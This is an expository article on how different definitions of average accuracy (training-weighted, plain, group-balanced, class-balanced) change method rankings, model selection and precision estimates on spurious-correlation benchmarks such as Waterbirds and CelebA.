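Their in-distribution accuracy is 0.9 times majority accuracy plus 0.1 times minority accuracy, and their out-of-distribution accuracy gives each subpopulation a weight of 0.5. These weights can hide a trade-off. If minority accuracy falls by half a point for each point that majority accuracy gains, in-distribution accuracy rises by 0.85 points and out-of-distribution accuracy by 0.25. A plot of the two averages then slopes upwards even though minority accuracy is falling.

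But the curvature is a finding about the models, because the weights cannot create it. If the accuracies on two fixed subpopulations lie on a straight line, any two weighted averages of them do too. Changing the weights can change the line's slope or reverse its sign, so the slope is partly a result of the weights.

Liang and colleagues imagine flipping a coin to decide which of two models classifies each image. The combined classifier's expected accuracies lie on the straight line between those of the two models, and varying the coin's bias gives every point on that line. These combinations are therefore possible, but the trained models' accuracies lie away from such lines.

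In a controlled experiment, Liang and colleagues found that the plot curved more as the spurious correlation grew stronger. They trained models on CIFAR-10 images of birds, cars, horses and planes to distinguish things that fly from things that move on land. The misleading cue was whether the image showed a vehicle or an animal. They held the training set at 10,000 images, with 6,000 vehicles and 4,000 animals, and changed only how strongly the cue predicted the label.

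The probit transformation straightened the relationship on the three datasets without a spurious correlation, but the relationship stayed curved on the three with one, including Waterbirds. Liang and colleagues also found this curve when they tested group DRO and two other robust methods on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings.

A single slope is a poor summary of such a curve because it depends on which part of the curve the models cover. A set of weak models could give a negative slope and a set of strong ones a positive slope, even with the same dataset and the same definition of average accuracy.

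### Recent doubts about accuracy on the line

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that the upward line can result from mixing different kinds of test images. Its method, OODSelect, searches a test set for images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. In widely used benchmarks, it found coherent subsets with this pattern, some containing more than half of the test set.

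A test set can show a positive relationship overall and a negative one in a subset, because the covariance for the whole set is the weighted sum of the covariances for its parts, and a positive part can outweigh a negative one. A search for negative relationships will tend to find some by chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for subsets that are both large and coherent.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2026) treats accuracy on the line as a sign that a benchmark may be flawed. It derives conditions under which a shifted test set reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and finds that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets it examined show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are poor tests of whether a model has stopped relying on spurious features.

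Waterbirds shows why such a check needs a carefully chosen set of models. Relying on the background clearly lowers accuracy on its worst group, yet the ERM models of Izmailov and colleagues still show a strong upward trend, probably because better pretrained networks recognise birds better on any background. Comparing models with the same architecture and pretraining would remove much of that effect.

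## Does the average change which method or model looks best?

The choice of average can change which method ranks first and which version of a model a researcher keeps. On CelebA, methods with a high plain average tend to have a low group-balanced average. On Waterbirds, the plain and group-balanced averages put the methods in nearly the same order, but the training-weighted average probably moves ERM from last place to above one of the best methods.

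### The same pruned models under two averages

*DRoP* scores the same Waterbirds models with both the training-weighted and the plain average. To decide how much of each group to keep, its pruning method, also called DRoP, trains a preliminary model and measures that model's error rate on each group. It then keeps a share of each group in proportion to the error rate, choosing the images at random. If a group has too few images to fill its share, the method keeps the whole group and divides the shortfall among the other groups in the same way.

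This removes mostly easy images. The table shows the rule applied to Classifier A, the hypothetical ERM-like model from earlier, which correctly classifies 99.5% of landbirds on land but only 65% of waterbirds on land.

| Group | All data | 40% kept | 10% kept | Training weight | Plain weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 621 | 69 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 184 | 145 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
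| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 56 | 56 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 1,057 | 209 | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| All | 4,795 | 1,918 | 479 | | |

When 40% of the data is kept, every removed image shows a landbird on land. That group's share of the training images falls from 73% to 32%, and to 14% when 10% of the data is kept. The group still has 73% of the weight in the training-weighted average, because those weights come from the original training set.

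*DRoP* ran the experiment on ResNet-50, a standard image model, with three random seeds. When groups are weighted by their share of the training data, average accuracy falls sharply once the paper's quotas keep 40% of the data or less. With the plain average, random pruning with the same quotas "remains strong relative to other methods".

The difference comes from how each average weights the groups. If accuracy on landbirds on land falls by 10 points, the training-weighted average falls by 7.3 points and the plain average by 3.9. If accuracy on landbirds on water also rises by 10 points, the training-weighted average recovers only 0.4 points, while the plain average recovers all 3.9.

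Two features of the experiment limit what readers can conclude about the ranking. *DRoP* reserved half of the test set for validation, which left about 320 images of waterbirds on land for testing. At 85% accuracy, the standard error for that group is 2 percentage points. *DRoP* also copied the results of four methods that train on the full dataset, including Just Train Twice, from *Discovering environments with XRM* (2024). Comparing those methods' averages with the pruned models' averages is fair only if the XRM paper also used training weights, which *DRoP* does not establish.

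### Re-ranking the SubpopBench methods

Yang and colleagues' full results tables list the plain, group-balanced and class-balanced averages for every method, so readers can rank the methods by each average. For each method, Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, then retrained with the best one using three random seeds.

They did this under three conditions, depending on whether group labels were available for training, validation or neither. When labels were available for both, they chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself, so those results show the best each method could do rather than what a user should expect.

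The table compares the rankings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Waterbirds has only one column because its two balanced averages are equal.

| Group labels available for | Methods | Waterbirds: plain and balanced | CelebA: plain and group-balanced | CelebA: plain and class-balanced | CelebA: group- and class-balanced |
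|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 19 | 0.95 | −0.36 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Validation only | 17 | 0.92 | −0.29 | −0.01 | 0.76 |
| Neither | 17 | 0.88 | −0.47 | −0.40 | 0.79 |

On Waterbirds, the choice between plain and balanced averages has little effect on how methods rank. With all labels available, 12 of the 171 pairs of methods change order. Only two of these pairs differ on both averages by more than the sum of the two methods' standard deviations.

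One of the two pairs is MMD and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which each rank first on one of the averages. MMD, which trains a network to produce similar internal features for every group, has the highest plain average at 93.0 ± 0.1, against 92.3 ± 0.2 for DFR. On the balanced average, DFR comes first with 92.1 ± 0.1 and MMD is fourth with 90.5 ± 0.2.

The two averages together reveal how accurate each method is on each class. If L is the accuracy on landbirds and W the accuracy on waterbirds:

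plain average = 0.778L + 0.222W

balanced average = (L + W) / 2

Solving these equations gives accuracies of 95.0% on landbirds and 86.0% on waterbirds for MMD, and 92.5% and 91.7% for DFR. MMD has the higher plain average because most test images show landbirds, on which it is more accurate than DFR.

The other pair is in the middle of the table. Focal loss, which puts less weight on images the model already classifies well, beats the reweighting method SqrtReWeight by 0.6 points on the plain average but trails it by 1.0 point on the balanced average.

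### Larger reversals on CelebA

On CelebA, the order changes much more. The table shows eight of the 19 methods with all group labels available. Each method's place is in parentheses, and an equals sign marks a tie.

| Method | Plain | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.4% (1) | 85.8% (15) | 93.1% (=10) |
| CVaRDRO | 95.2% (2) | 86.7% (13) | 92.2% (16) |
| ERM | 95.1% (3) | 86.9% (=11) | 93.4% (=4) |
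| LISA | 92.6% (9) | 92.0% (=5) | 94.0% (1) |
| MMD | 92.5% (=10) | 68.5% (19) | 74.3% (19) |
| DFR | 91.9% (=13) | 92.3% (4) | 93.1% (=10) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (16) | 92.6% (=1) | 93.3% (=7) |
| CBLoss | 91.2% (17) | 92.6% (=1) | 93.2% (9) |

Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels, and LISA blends images selectively within and across attribute values. CVaRDRO concentrates on the images with the highest loss. CBLoss gives more weight to rare classes, or to rare groups when group labels are available.

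Random variation between runs cannot explain these changes. The six methods with the highest plain averages are mixup, CVaRDRO, ERM, focal loss and two others. Ten other methods, including group DRO, DFR and all those that reweight or resample the data, have lower plain averages than these six but higher group-balanced averages. Pairing each of the six with each of the ten gives 60 pairs, and in every pair the two methods differ on both averages by more than the sum of their standard deviations.

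The class-balanced average separates the methods much less. Sixteen of the 19 methods score between 92.2% and 94.0%, and many of the rankings in that column therefore depend on a few tenths of a point. ERM leads DFR by 0.3 points on this average, which is within the reported spread. It leads by 3.2 points on the plain average and trails by 5.4 on the group-balanced one.

A method can have a high plain average and still classify one class poorly. MMD's plain average is 92.5%, slightly above DFR's 91.9%, though the difference is within the spread. But MMD's plain and class-balanced averages imply that it recognises 99% of people who are not blond and only half of those who are, while DFR recognises about 95% of blond people.

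The rankings also change a lot when no group labels are available, the condition that Yang and colleagues consider hardest and most realistic. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on images that a briefly trained model got wrong, then has the highest plain average of 17 methods, 95.9%, but it ranks sixteenth on both balanced averages and its worst-group accuracy is 48.3%. DFR moves the other way, from sixteenth on the plain average to second on the group-balanced one.

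### Where ERM would rank with training weights

Yang and colleagues do not report the training-weighted average, but their Waterbirds figures limit what it could be. With all group labels available, ERM ranks last of the 19 methods on both the plain average (84.1%) and the balanced average (83.1%). DFR ranks third on the plain average and first on the balanced average.

DFR's training-weighted average can be at most about 93.5%. DFR classifies 92.5% of landbirds correctly, and its accuracy is at least 91.0% in every group, so it can classify at most 93.9% of landbirds on land correctly. By the same reasoning, it can classify at most 92.5% of waterbirds on water correctly. These two groups have 95% of the training weight.

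ERM's training-weighted average could be higher than DFR's maximum. ERM's figures imply that it gets 84.9% of landbirds and 81.3% of waterbirds right. If waterbirds on land are its worst group, at 69.1%, it must get 93.5% of waterbirds on water right. Its average is then above DFR's maximum if it also gets more than about 95% of landbirds on land right.

An ordinary model should manage that easily, since these birds appear on their usual background. If ERM classified 98.5% of them correctly, its training-weighted average would be about 96%. ERM ranks last on both of the benchmark's averages, but it would then overtake the method that ranks first on the balanced average, with no change to either model.

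### How a mixed table can reverse the order

A table can put methods in the wrong order if it takes one method's average from a paper that uses training weights and another's from a paper that uses the plain average. Jo and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both state their definitions, so their Waterbirds results show the problem clearly. Suppose that someone compares ERM with mixup by copying one number from each paper:

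| Comparison | ERM | Mixup | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM from Jo and colleagues, mixup from Yang and colleagues | 97.3% (training-weighted) | 89.5% (plain) | ERM ahead by 7.8 points |
| Both from Yang and colleagues | 84.1% (plain) | 89.5% (plain) | Mixup ahead by 5.4 points |

Mixup may also be ahead of ERM on the training-weighted average. Its lead is about 1.4 points if the ERM and mixup models of Yang and colleagues are equally accurate on landbirds on land and both do worst on waterbirds on land. In that case, the mixed comparison ranks the two models wrongly under both definitions.

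This table is an illustration, not one that either paper published, though the published table of Garg and colleagues probably does mix definitions.

Mixing the two definitions is riskiest for methods with very uneven group accuracies. On Waterbirds, a model's training-weighted and plain averages can differ by at most 45% of the gap between its best and worst groups. DFR's group accuracies in the benchmark span at most 2.9 points, so its two averages differ by at most 1.3 points. ERM's can span 30.9 points, which allows a difference of almost 14. A table that mixes the definitions is therefore fairly safe for comparing two robust methods that are several points apart, but not for comparing either with ERM.

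### Choosing which model to keep

Researchers also use averages to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. A poor choice here lowers the model's worst-group accuracy, and reporting a different average afterwards won't raise it.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2022) tested seven training methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, and ran each combination five times. Choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points, depending on the method, when averaged over the four datasets. The drop was 15.6 points for ERM and 14.9 for group DRO.

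The loss was smallest for a method that discards images until all groups are the same size, and largest for one that discards images until all classes are the same size. How good a method looks therefore depends partly on how researchers choose among its models.

Yang and colleagues compared ways of deciding, without group labels, when to stop training. For many models, they measured worst-group accuracy at the point in training where each validation measure peaked, and compared it with the best the model reached at any point. The table shows the average shortfall in percentage points, with the reported spread.

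| Validation measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | Mean over 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 0.8 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Class-balanced average | 1.3 ± 1.9 | 4.4 ± 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Plain average | 7.2 ± 11.7 | 18.6 ± 12.0 | 10.2 |

The spreads are large, and a loss can't be negative because no stopping point can beat the best one. A mean of 7.2 with a spread of 11.7 therefore suggests that many Waterbirds models lose little with the plain average and a few lose a great deal. On both datasets, the difference between worst-class accuracy and the class-balanced average is small compared with the spread, so neither is clearly better.

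The plain average is probably more misleading on CelebA than on Waterbirds because blond men make up only 0.9% of the CelebA validation images. Waterbirds on land make up 11.1% of the Waterbirds validation images, so failing on them lowers the average noticeably more. The class-balanced average gives blond men only 3% of the weight in validation, but it also favours models that recognise more blond women, and those models tend to do better on blond men too.

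The Waterbirds figure may also be optimistic, because real projects may not have a balanced validation set. If the validation set is a random part of the training data, its plain average estimates the training-weighted average. Classifier A then beats the hypothetical robust Classifier B by 97.4% to 93.9%, so someone choosing by this average would keep A, even though its worst-group accuracy is 65% and B's is 91%. On the balanced validation set, B has the higher plain average, at 92.9% to A's 87.6%.

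The rule for choosing models can change how a method ranks by average accuracy. Just Train Twice does not use group labels in training, so for this method the benchmark's conditions differ only in how the model is chosen. On CelebA, Just Train Twice had a plain average of 90.4%, eighteenth of 19 methods, when Yang and colleagues chose models by worst-group accuracy on the test set, and 95.9%, the highest of 17, when they chose by worst-class accuracy on the validation set.

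### Accuracy limits in tuning

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Fair Classification without Sensitive Attribute Access* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2023) defines tuning as a search for the model with the best fairness score among those whose average accuracy falls between a lower and an upper bound set by the user. One of the fairness scores it uses is worst-group accuracy.

Antigone is a method for cases where nobody has group labels, even for validation. It trains ordinary models and treats the validation images that a model gets wrong as a stand-in for the disadvantaged groups. On CelebA, 65% of the blond people whom an ordinary model misclassified were men, compared with 4% of those it classified correctly.

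To find the most useful substitute labels, Antigone compares the average image of each model's correctly classified set with that of its misclassified set, and picks the model whose two averages differ most. Researchers can then use these labels to tune another method, such as Just Train Twice.

The effects of the accuracy limits depend on how the average is defined. Suppose Classifiers A and B are the only candidates on Waterbirds. The ranges in this table are invented.

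| Allowed average accuracy | Models allowed, training-weighted | Models allowed, plain |
|---|---|---|
| 96–98% | A | Neither |
| 92–95% | B | B |
| 86–90% | Neither | A |

A user who wanted to stay close to ERM's published average of 97% might choose the first range. It would exclude the robust model under training weights and both models under the plain average. In that last case, the user might wrongly conclude that the training had failed.

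Veldanda and colleagues define average accuracy as the probability that a prediction is correct, which depends on the mix of images. Antigone's users would usually have to estimate it by counting correct predictions, because they lack the group labels needed for reweighting. On the standard Waterbirds validation set, counting gives the plain average. On a random sample of the training data, it estimates the training-weighted average, so the same limits could select a different model.

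On CelebA, the plain and training-weighted averages are too similar for the choice between them to matter much, but a minimum set on the class-balanced average can admit different methods than the same minimum set on the plain average. In the results that Yang and colleagues report with all group labels available, ERM meets a 93% minimum on the plain average, at 95.1%, but DFR misses it, at 91.9%. Both meet it on the class-balanced average, at 93.4% and 93.1%, so the user could choose DFR and get a worst-group accuracy of 90.4% instead of ERM's 62.6%.

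### Disagreements that no average can repair

Agreeing on one definition of average accuracy would not produce one reliable ranking of methods. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on how the groups are weighted, yet it also ranks methods differently on different datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues reported on different datasets, and found that the results on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

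Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in varied surroundings. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Worst-group accuracy varied about equally on both benchmarks, so Bell and colleagues rule out the explanation that one had become too easy to show differences between the methods.

In the benchmark's tables, with all group labels available, ranking the 19 methods by worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and on CelebA gives a rank correlation of 0.59. MMD, for example, is fifth on Waterbirds, with 83.9%, and last on CelebA, with 24.4%. The rank correlation between the plain and group-balanced averages is 0.95 on Waterbirds and −0.36 on CelebA. Roughly, then, switching averages changes the order of the methods less than switching datasets does on Waterbirds, but more on CelebA.

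Results also differ between papers that use the same dataset and the same measure. On Waterbirds, group DRO's lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy is 27.7 points in Sagawa et al., 9.5 in Yang et al. and 1.6 in Idrissi et al. Most of the difference comes from ERM, which scores 63.7%, 69.1% and 85.5% respectively. The papers differ in which settings they tried and how they chose among them, and those choices can matter as much as the training method.

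Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand. They measure similarity by how much the misleading cue adds to a task's difficulty. They train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on rare groups, then compare the probabilities the two models give to the correct labels in the worst group. The score is the logarithm of the ratio, so it is higher when reweighting helps more. It is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted model does worse than ERM on the worst group.

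## Which average suits which purpose, and how far can it be trusted?

The training-weighted average is suited to predicting accuracy on new images like the training data, and the group-balanced average is suited to comparisons that should count every group equally. The class-balanced average suits tasks with a rare class, and the plain test average is the easiest to compute and check. All four depend on correct labels and on test images that resemble, within each group, the images the model will be used on. Changing the weights cannot correct for wrong labels or unrepresentative images within a group.

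### The training-weighted average

This average is useful for estimating how often a model will be right if the mix of images stays the same. The main objection is that it gives minority groups almost no weight, so it can be a poor guide once the mix changes.

*Understanding new tasks through the lens of training data via exponential tilting* (2022) provides evidence for both points. Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues fitted 120 simple classifiers to Waterbirds images, using features from a pretrained network. Some classifiers counted all training images equally, while others gave extra weight to rare classes or rare groups. The researchers chose the classifier with the highest accuracy on images with the same mix as the training data, and tested it on five other mixes.

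They also tried choosing with their own method, ExTRA, which reweights the labelled images to resemble a set of unlabelled images from the target mix, without using group labels.

| Target mix | Accuracy if chosen on the training mix | Accuracy if chosen with ExTRA | Rank correlation of training-mix and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual backgrounds only | 97.8% | 97.8% | 0.96 |
| Land backgrounds only | 85.4% | 81.9% | 0.81 |
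| All four groups | 80.3% | 85.6% | 0.26 |
| Water backgrounds only | 73.7% | 75.7% | −0.32 |
| Unusual backgrounds only | 61.6% | 74.1% | −0.52 |

The classifiers that scored higher on the training mix almost always did better on birds on their usual background, but they tended to do worse on birds on unusual backgrounds.

ExTRA helped most where the mix changed most, but it chose a worse classifier for land backgrounds. Its results also depended on the starting point of the calculation, with a spread of 4.7 points on unusual backgrounds. Someone who knows the target's group shares can apply them directly to the group accuracies instead of estimating weights. The study's target set seems to include every validation image twice, but this leaves the group shares almost unchanged.

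### The plain test average

Anyone with a model's predictions can check the plain average by counting, and on CelebA it nearly equals the training-weighted average.

The plain average on Waterbirds depends on what share of the test birds the dataset's creators placed on their usual background. If they had placed 70% there instead of half, the plain average of Classifier A, the hypothetical ERM-like model from earlier, would be 92.0% instead of 87.6%.

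Researchers in other fields correct for similar effects. *Use as Directed?* (2025), which evaluates software for checking the rigour of published papers, adjusts its accuracy figures to reduce inaccuracies caused by how its test set was built.

### The group-balanced average

A classifier that uses only the misleading cue scores 50% on this average, which makes the average useful for detecting reliance on the cue.

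The usual objection is that no natural population has this mix, but that matters only to someone who wants a forecast.

A low group-balanced average also does not prove that a classifier relies on the cue. A classifier with 84.9% accuracy in every group would have the same average as Classifier A without favouring either background. The differences between groups are more informative. Classifier A is 19.5 points more accurate on landbirds when they appear on land, and 30 points more accurate on waterbirds when they appear on water.

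### The class-balanced average

A model cannot score well on class-balanced accuracy by neglecting a rare class. In a simulated example in *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025), an ordinary model had an accuracy of 88% but a class-balanced accuracy of only 57%. Giving the rare class more weight in training raised class-balanced accuracy to 69% but lowered accuracy to 68%. The ordinary model's predicted probabilities were also closer to the true class proportions.

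The problem also occurs with faces. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) reports that a network trained without balancing did worse than chance on the rarer class for three facial attributes, although that class made up about a quarter of the images.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) argues that weights should reflect how serious each kind of error is, not the balance of classes. If missing a blond person and wrongly calling someone blond are equally serious, the paper's weighted accuracy equals plain accuracy, so weighting the classes equally needs some other justification.

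On CelebA, the more serious objection is the one raised earlier, that a high class-balanced average can hide failure on blond men.

### How precise is each average?

If the sampling errors of the groups are independent, the binomial standard error used earlier extends to a weighted average:

standard error = √(sum over groups of w² × a(1 − a)/n)

Here w is the group's weight, a is its accuracy and n is its number of test images. For Classifier A with training weights, this gives:

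√(0.730² × 0.995 × 0.005/2,255 + 0.038² × 0.80 × 0.20/2,255 + 0.012² × 0.65 × 0.35/642 + 0.220² × 0.95 × 0.05/642) = 0.0022

That is about 0.2 percentage points. The next table compares it with the other averages and with Classifier B, the hypothetical robust model.

| Model | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced or class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.22 points | 0.40 points | 0.56 points |
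| Classifier B | 0.42 points | 0.34 points | 0.41 points |

Classifier A's accuracy is least certain on the minority groups, where it makes many mistakes. These groups get 5% of the weight in the training-weighted average but 50% in the plain average, so the plain average has the larger standard error. Landbirds on water alone account for about two thirds of the plain average's variance.

Classifier B makes mistakes at a similar rate in every group, which reverses the order. The training-weighted average then depends heavily on landbirds on land, which carry 73% of the weight but make up only 39% of the test images. If the error rate were the same in every group, this average would be only as precise as an unweighted average over about 3,200 images, though the test set has 5,794.

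Sagawa and colleagues may have overlooked this effect. They report a standard deviation of 0.3 points for group DRO's average of 93.5% on Waterbirds, which matches the formula for a plain count, √(0.935 × 0.065/5,794). The weighted formula gives about 0.4 points for any group accuracies that fit their published results. The difference is too small to affect their conclusions.

The choice of average affects precision more on CelebA than on Waterbirds. ERM's plain average on CelebA has a standard error of 0.16 points, while the standard error of its group-balanced average is at least 0.9 points, because 180 photographs of blond men make up a quarter of the weight.

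These figures don't include variation between training runs, which papers often report instead. Jo and colleagues list a spread of 0.1 points for group DRO's Waterbirds average. Repeated runs use the same test images, so their results can be close even if a new set of images would give a noticeably different result.

### Wrong labels

Changing the weights changes the size of the error caused by wrong test labels but cannot remove it. If about 7% of the test "waterbirds" are really landbirds, as estimated earlier, a classifier that identified every bird correctly would lose about 1.6 points on the training-weighted average, 1.5 on the plain average and 3.4 on the balanced averages.

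Jo and colleagues tried correcting these labels for both group DRO and their extension of it, the hierarchical method. The next subsection describes the experiment behind the last row of the table.

| Version of Waterbirds | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average | Hierarchical method, worst group | Hierarchical method, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 90.6% | 92.7% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
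| Corrected labels | 94.1% | 94.7% | 95.1% | 96.3% |
| Corrected labels, different species in the minority group | 91.7% | 94.9% | 93.7% | 94.6% |

Correcting the labels seems to raise worst-group accuracy by about 4 points for both methods. The comparison is more reliable for the hierarchical method, because Jo and colleagues ran that method themselves on every version of the data. They took most baseline results on the original datasets from earlier papers, so other differences in training may explain part of group DRO's gain.

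The hierarchical method's average rose by 3.7 points, but scoring the same predictions against correct labels could add only about 1.6. The rest probably comes from training on better labels or from different settings.

CelebA's labels are harder to correct because people often disagree about hair colour. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label the same 1,000 images. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about whether the person was male on 23.

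Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA, and the dataset's hair labels contradict each other on 112 of them. These contradictions affect 7% of the paired images labelled blond but only 1.3% of those labelled non-blond. Such errors therefore harm accuracy more on the rarer blond class, which has half the weight in both balanced averages.

Errors in the gender labels, by contrast, put images in the wrong group. In an audit, Wu and colleagues judged that 4.2% of the images labelled male were wrong, compared with 0.2% of those labelled not male. If that rate holds in the test set, about 320 of the 7,715 images labelled male show women. If those women are blond as often as other women in the test set, about 65 of the 180 images labelled as blond men would show women.

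This is a rough upper estimate, since annotators may be less likely to mistake a blond woman for a man. But even a few such errors could make a model look more robust than it is. If 18 of the 180 were women and ERM classified all of them correctly, its accuracy on actual blond men would be only 42%, compared with the 47.8% measured on the whole group.

Poor labels can also make a model look worse than it is. The two people in Wu and colleagues' study agreed on pointy noses and oval faces about as often as they would by chance. These are two of the three attributes on which *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* reports accuracy below chance, so poor labels may partly explain the low accuracy.

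### Changes within a group

Reweighting works well when only the group shares change. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* simulated a case where two of four groups made up 80% of the original data but only 20% of the target data, while the distribution within each group stayed the same. A classifier that ignored the change was 53.5% accurate on the target data. One trained with reweighting reached 84.1%, close to the 85.3% of a classifier trained on labeled target data.

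Jo and colleagues created the opposite problem by changing the images within a group. In their shifted version of Waterbirds, the training images of waterbirds on land show only waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, and those in the test set show only seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans.

In the last row of the table above, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 2.4 points lower than on the corrected dataset, while its average is 0.2 points higher. Waterbirds on land have so little training weight that a 2.4-point fall in their accuracy lowers the average by only about 0.03 points.

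The label errors could have hidden this fall completely. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy appears to rise from 90.6% on the original dataset to 91.7% after the change of species, as though the change had helped. Jo and colleagues noticed this and ran the corrected version to check it.

The effect was much larger on CelebA, where they trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses.

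| Method | Worst group, original | Worst group, shifted | Average, original | Average, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| Hierarchical method | 90.4% | 72.1% | 92.7% | 91.3% |

Group DRO's accuracy on blond men fell by 29.5 points, but its average accuracy fell by only 0.2. Blond men have a weight of 0.9% in that average, so their drop alone would lower it by about 0.25 points. The group-balanced average would have fallen by 7.4 points if accuracy on the other groups had stayed the same. Few blond men in CelebA wear glasses, so the worst-group accuracies under the shift probably have large sampling errors.

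A group-balanced average would have shown the loss once someone tested on the new images, but no weighting of the four original groups could have predicted it. Researchers could split the groups further, for example by whether the person wears glasses, but the smallest groups would then have very few images.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also suggests that groups are not uniform. Its method gives each training image its own weight, with an average of 1 over the dataset. Among waterbirds on land, the middle half of the weights runs from 0.91 to 16.07. Some images in the group therefore get about average weight and others get far more, although a group average counts them all equally.

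### Reporting every group

The four group accuracies, together with the number of images in each group, are enough to compute every average discussed here and its standard error. An average and a worst-group accuracy are not. Sagawa and colleagues report 97.0% and 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, and both of these invented models match that pair:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 98.4% | 100% |
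| Landbirds on water | 63.7% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 100% | 88.3% |
| **Training-weighted average** | **97.0%** | **97.0%** |
| **Plain test average** | **81.2%** | **94.7%** |
| **Group-balanced average** | **81.4%** | **88.0%** |

Model 1 does badly on both kinds of bird when the background is unusual, while Model 2 has trouble only with waterbirds. The published pair of figures is consistent with either model, so the plain average is uncertain by 13.5 points.

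Average accuracies on several mixes of the groups reveal more about the accuracy on each group than a single average does. For the classifier chosen on the training mix, the accuracies that Maity and colleagues report imply group accuracies of roughly 97–100% for landbirds on land, 66–70% for landbirds on water, 34–44% for waterbirds on land and 90–100% for waterbirds on water. Reporting the four group accuracies directly would have been simpler and would have given exact values.

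Group accuracies also help readers work out which average a paper reports when it does not define it. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports an "average group accuracy" above 90% for every method on CelebA, including ERM, which gets 45% of blond men right. Despite its name, this cannot be the mean of the four group accuracies, which for ERM would be at most 86.25% even if the other three groups were at 100%.

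Liu and colleagues set a better example in *Just Train Twice* by listing ERM's accuracy on 16 groups of online comments. The accuracy ranges from 57.4% for toxic comments that mention Christians to 96.3% for non-toxic ones. Readers can calculate the mean over groups, 77.3%, but they would need the group sizes to weight the average by size.

Publishing two averages only partly solves the problem. *Who Called?* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which zebra finch in a group made a call, reports one average that counts ten birds equally and another that weights each bird by its number of test calls. One method leads another by 53.5% to 49.5% on the first average but trails it by 52.9% to 58.3% on the second. The paper correctly concludes that the same methods remain at the top, but the best one depends on which average is used.

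Looking beyond the average matters most when a method neglects some categories entirely. In one comparison in *DRoP*, a pruning method had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. When the method kept only 10% of the data, it removed every training image of some classes. *DRoP* therefore also reports the worst class accuracy, the gap between the best and worst classes, and the standard deviation across classes. Readers can compute the same measures for Waterbirds and CelebA from a full list of group accuracies.

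Researchers need to publish the model's prediction for each test image, not just group totals, so that others can correct wrong labels or divide the groups in a new way.
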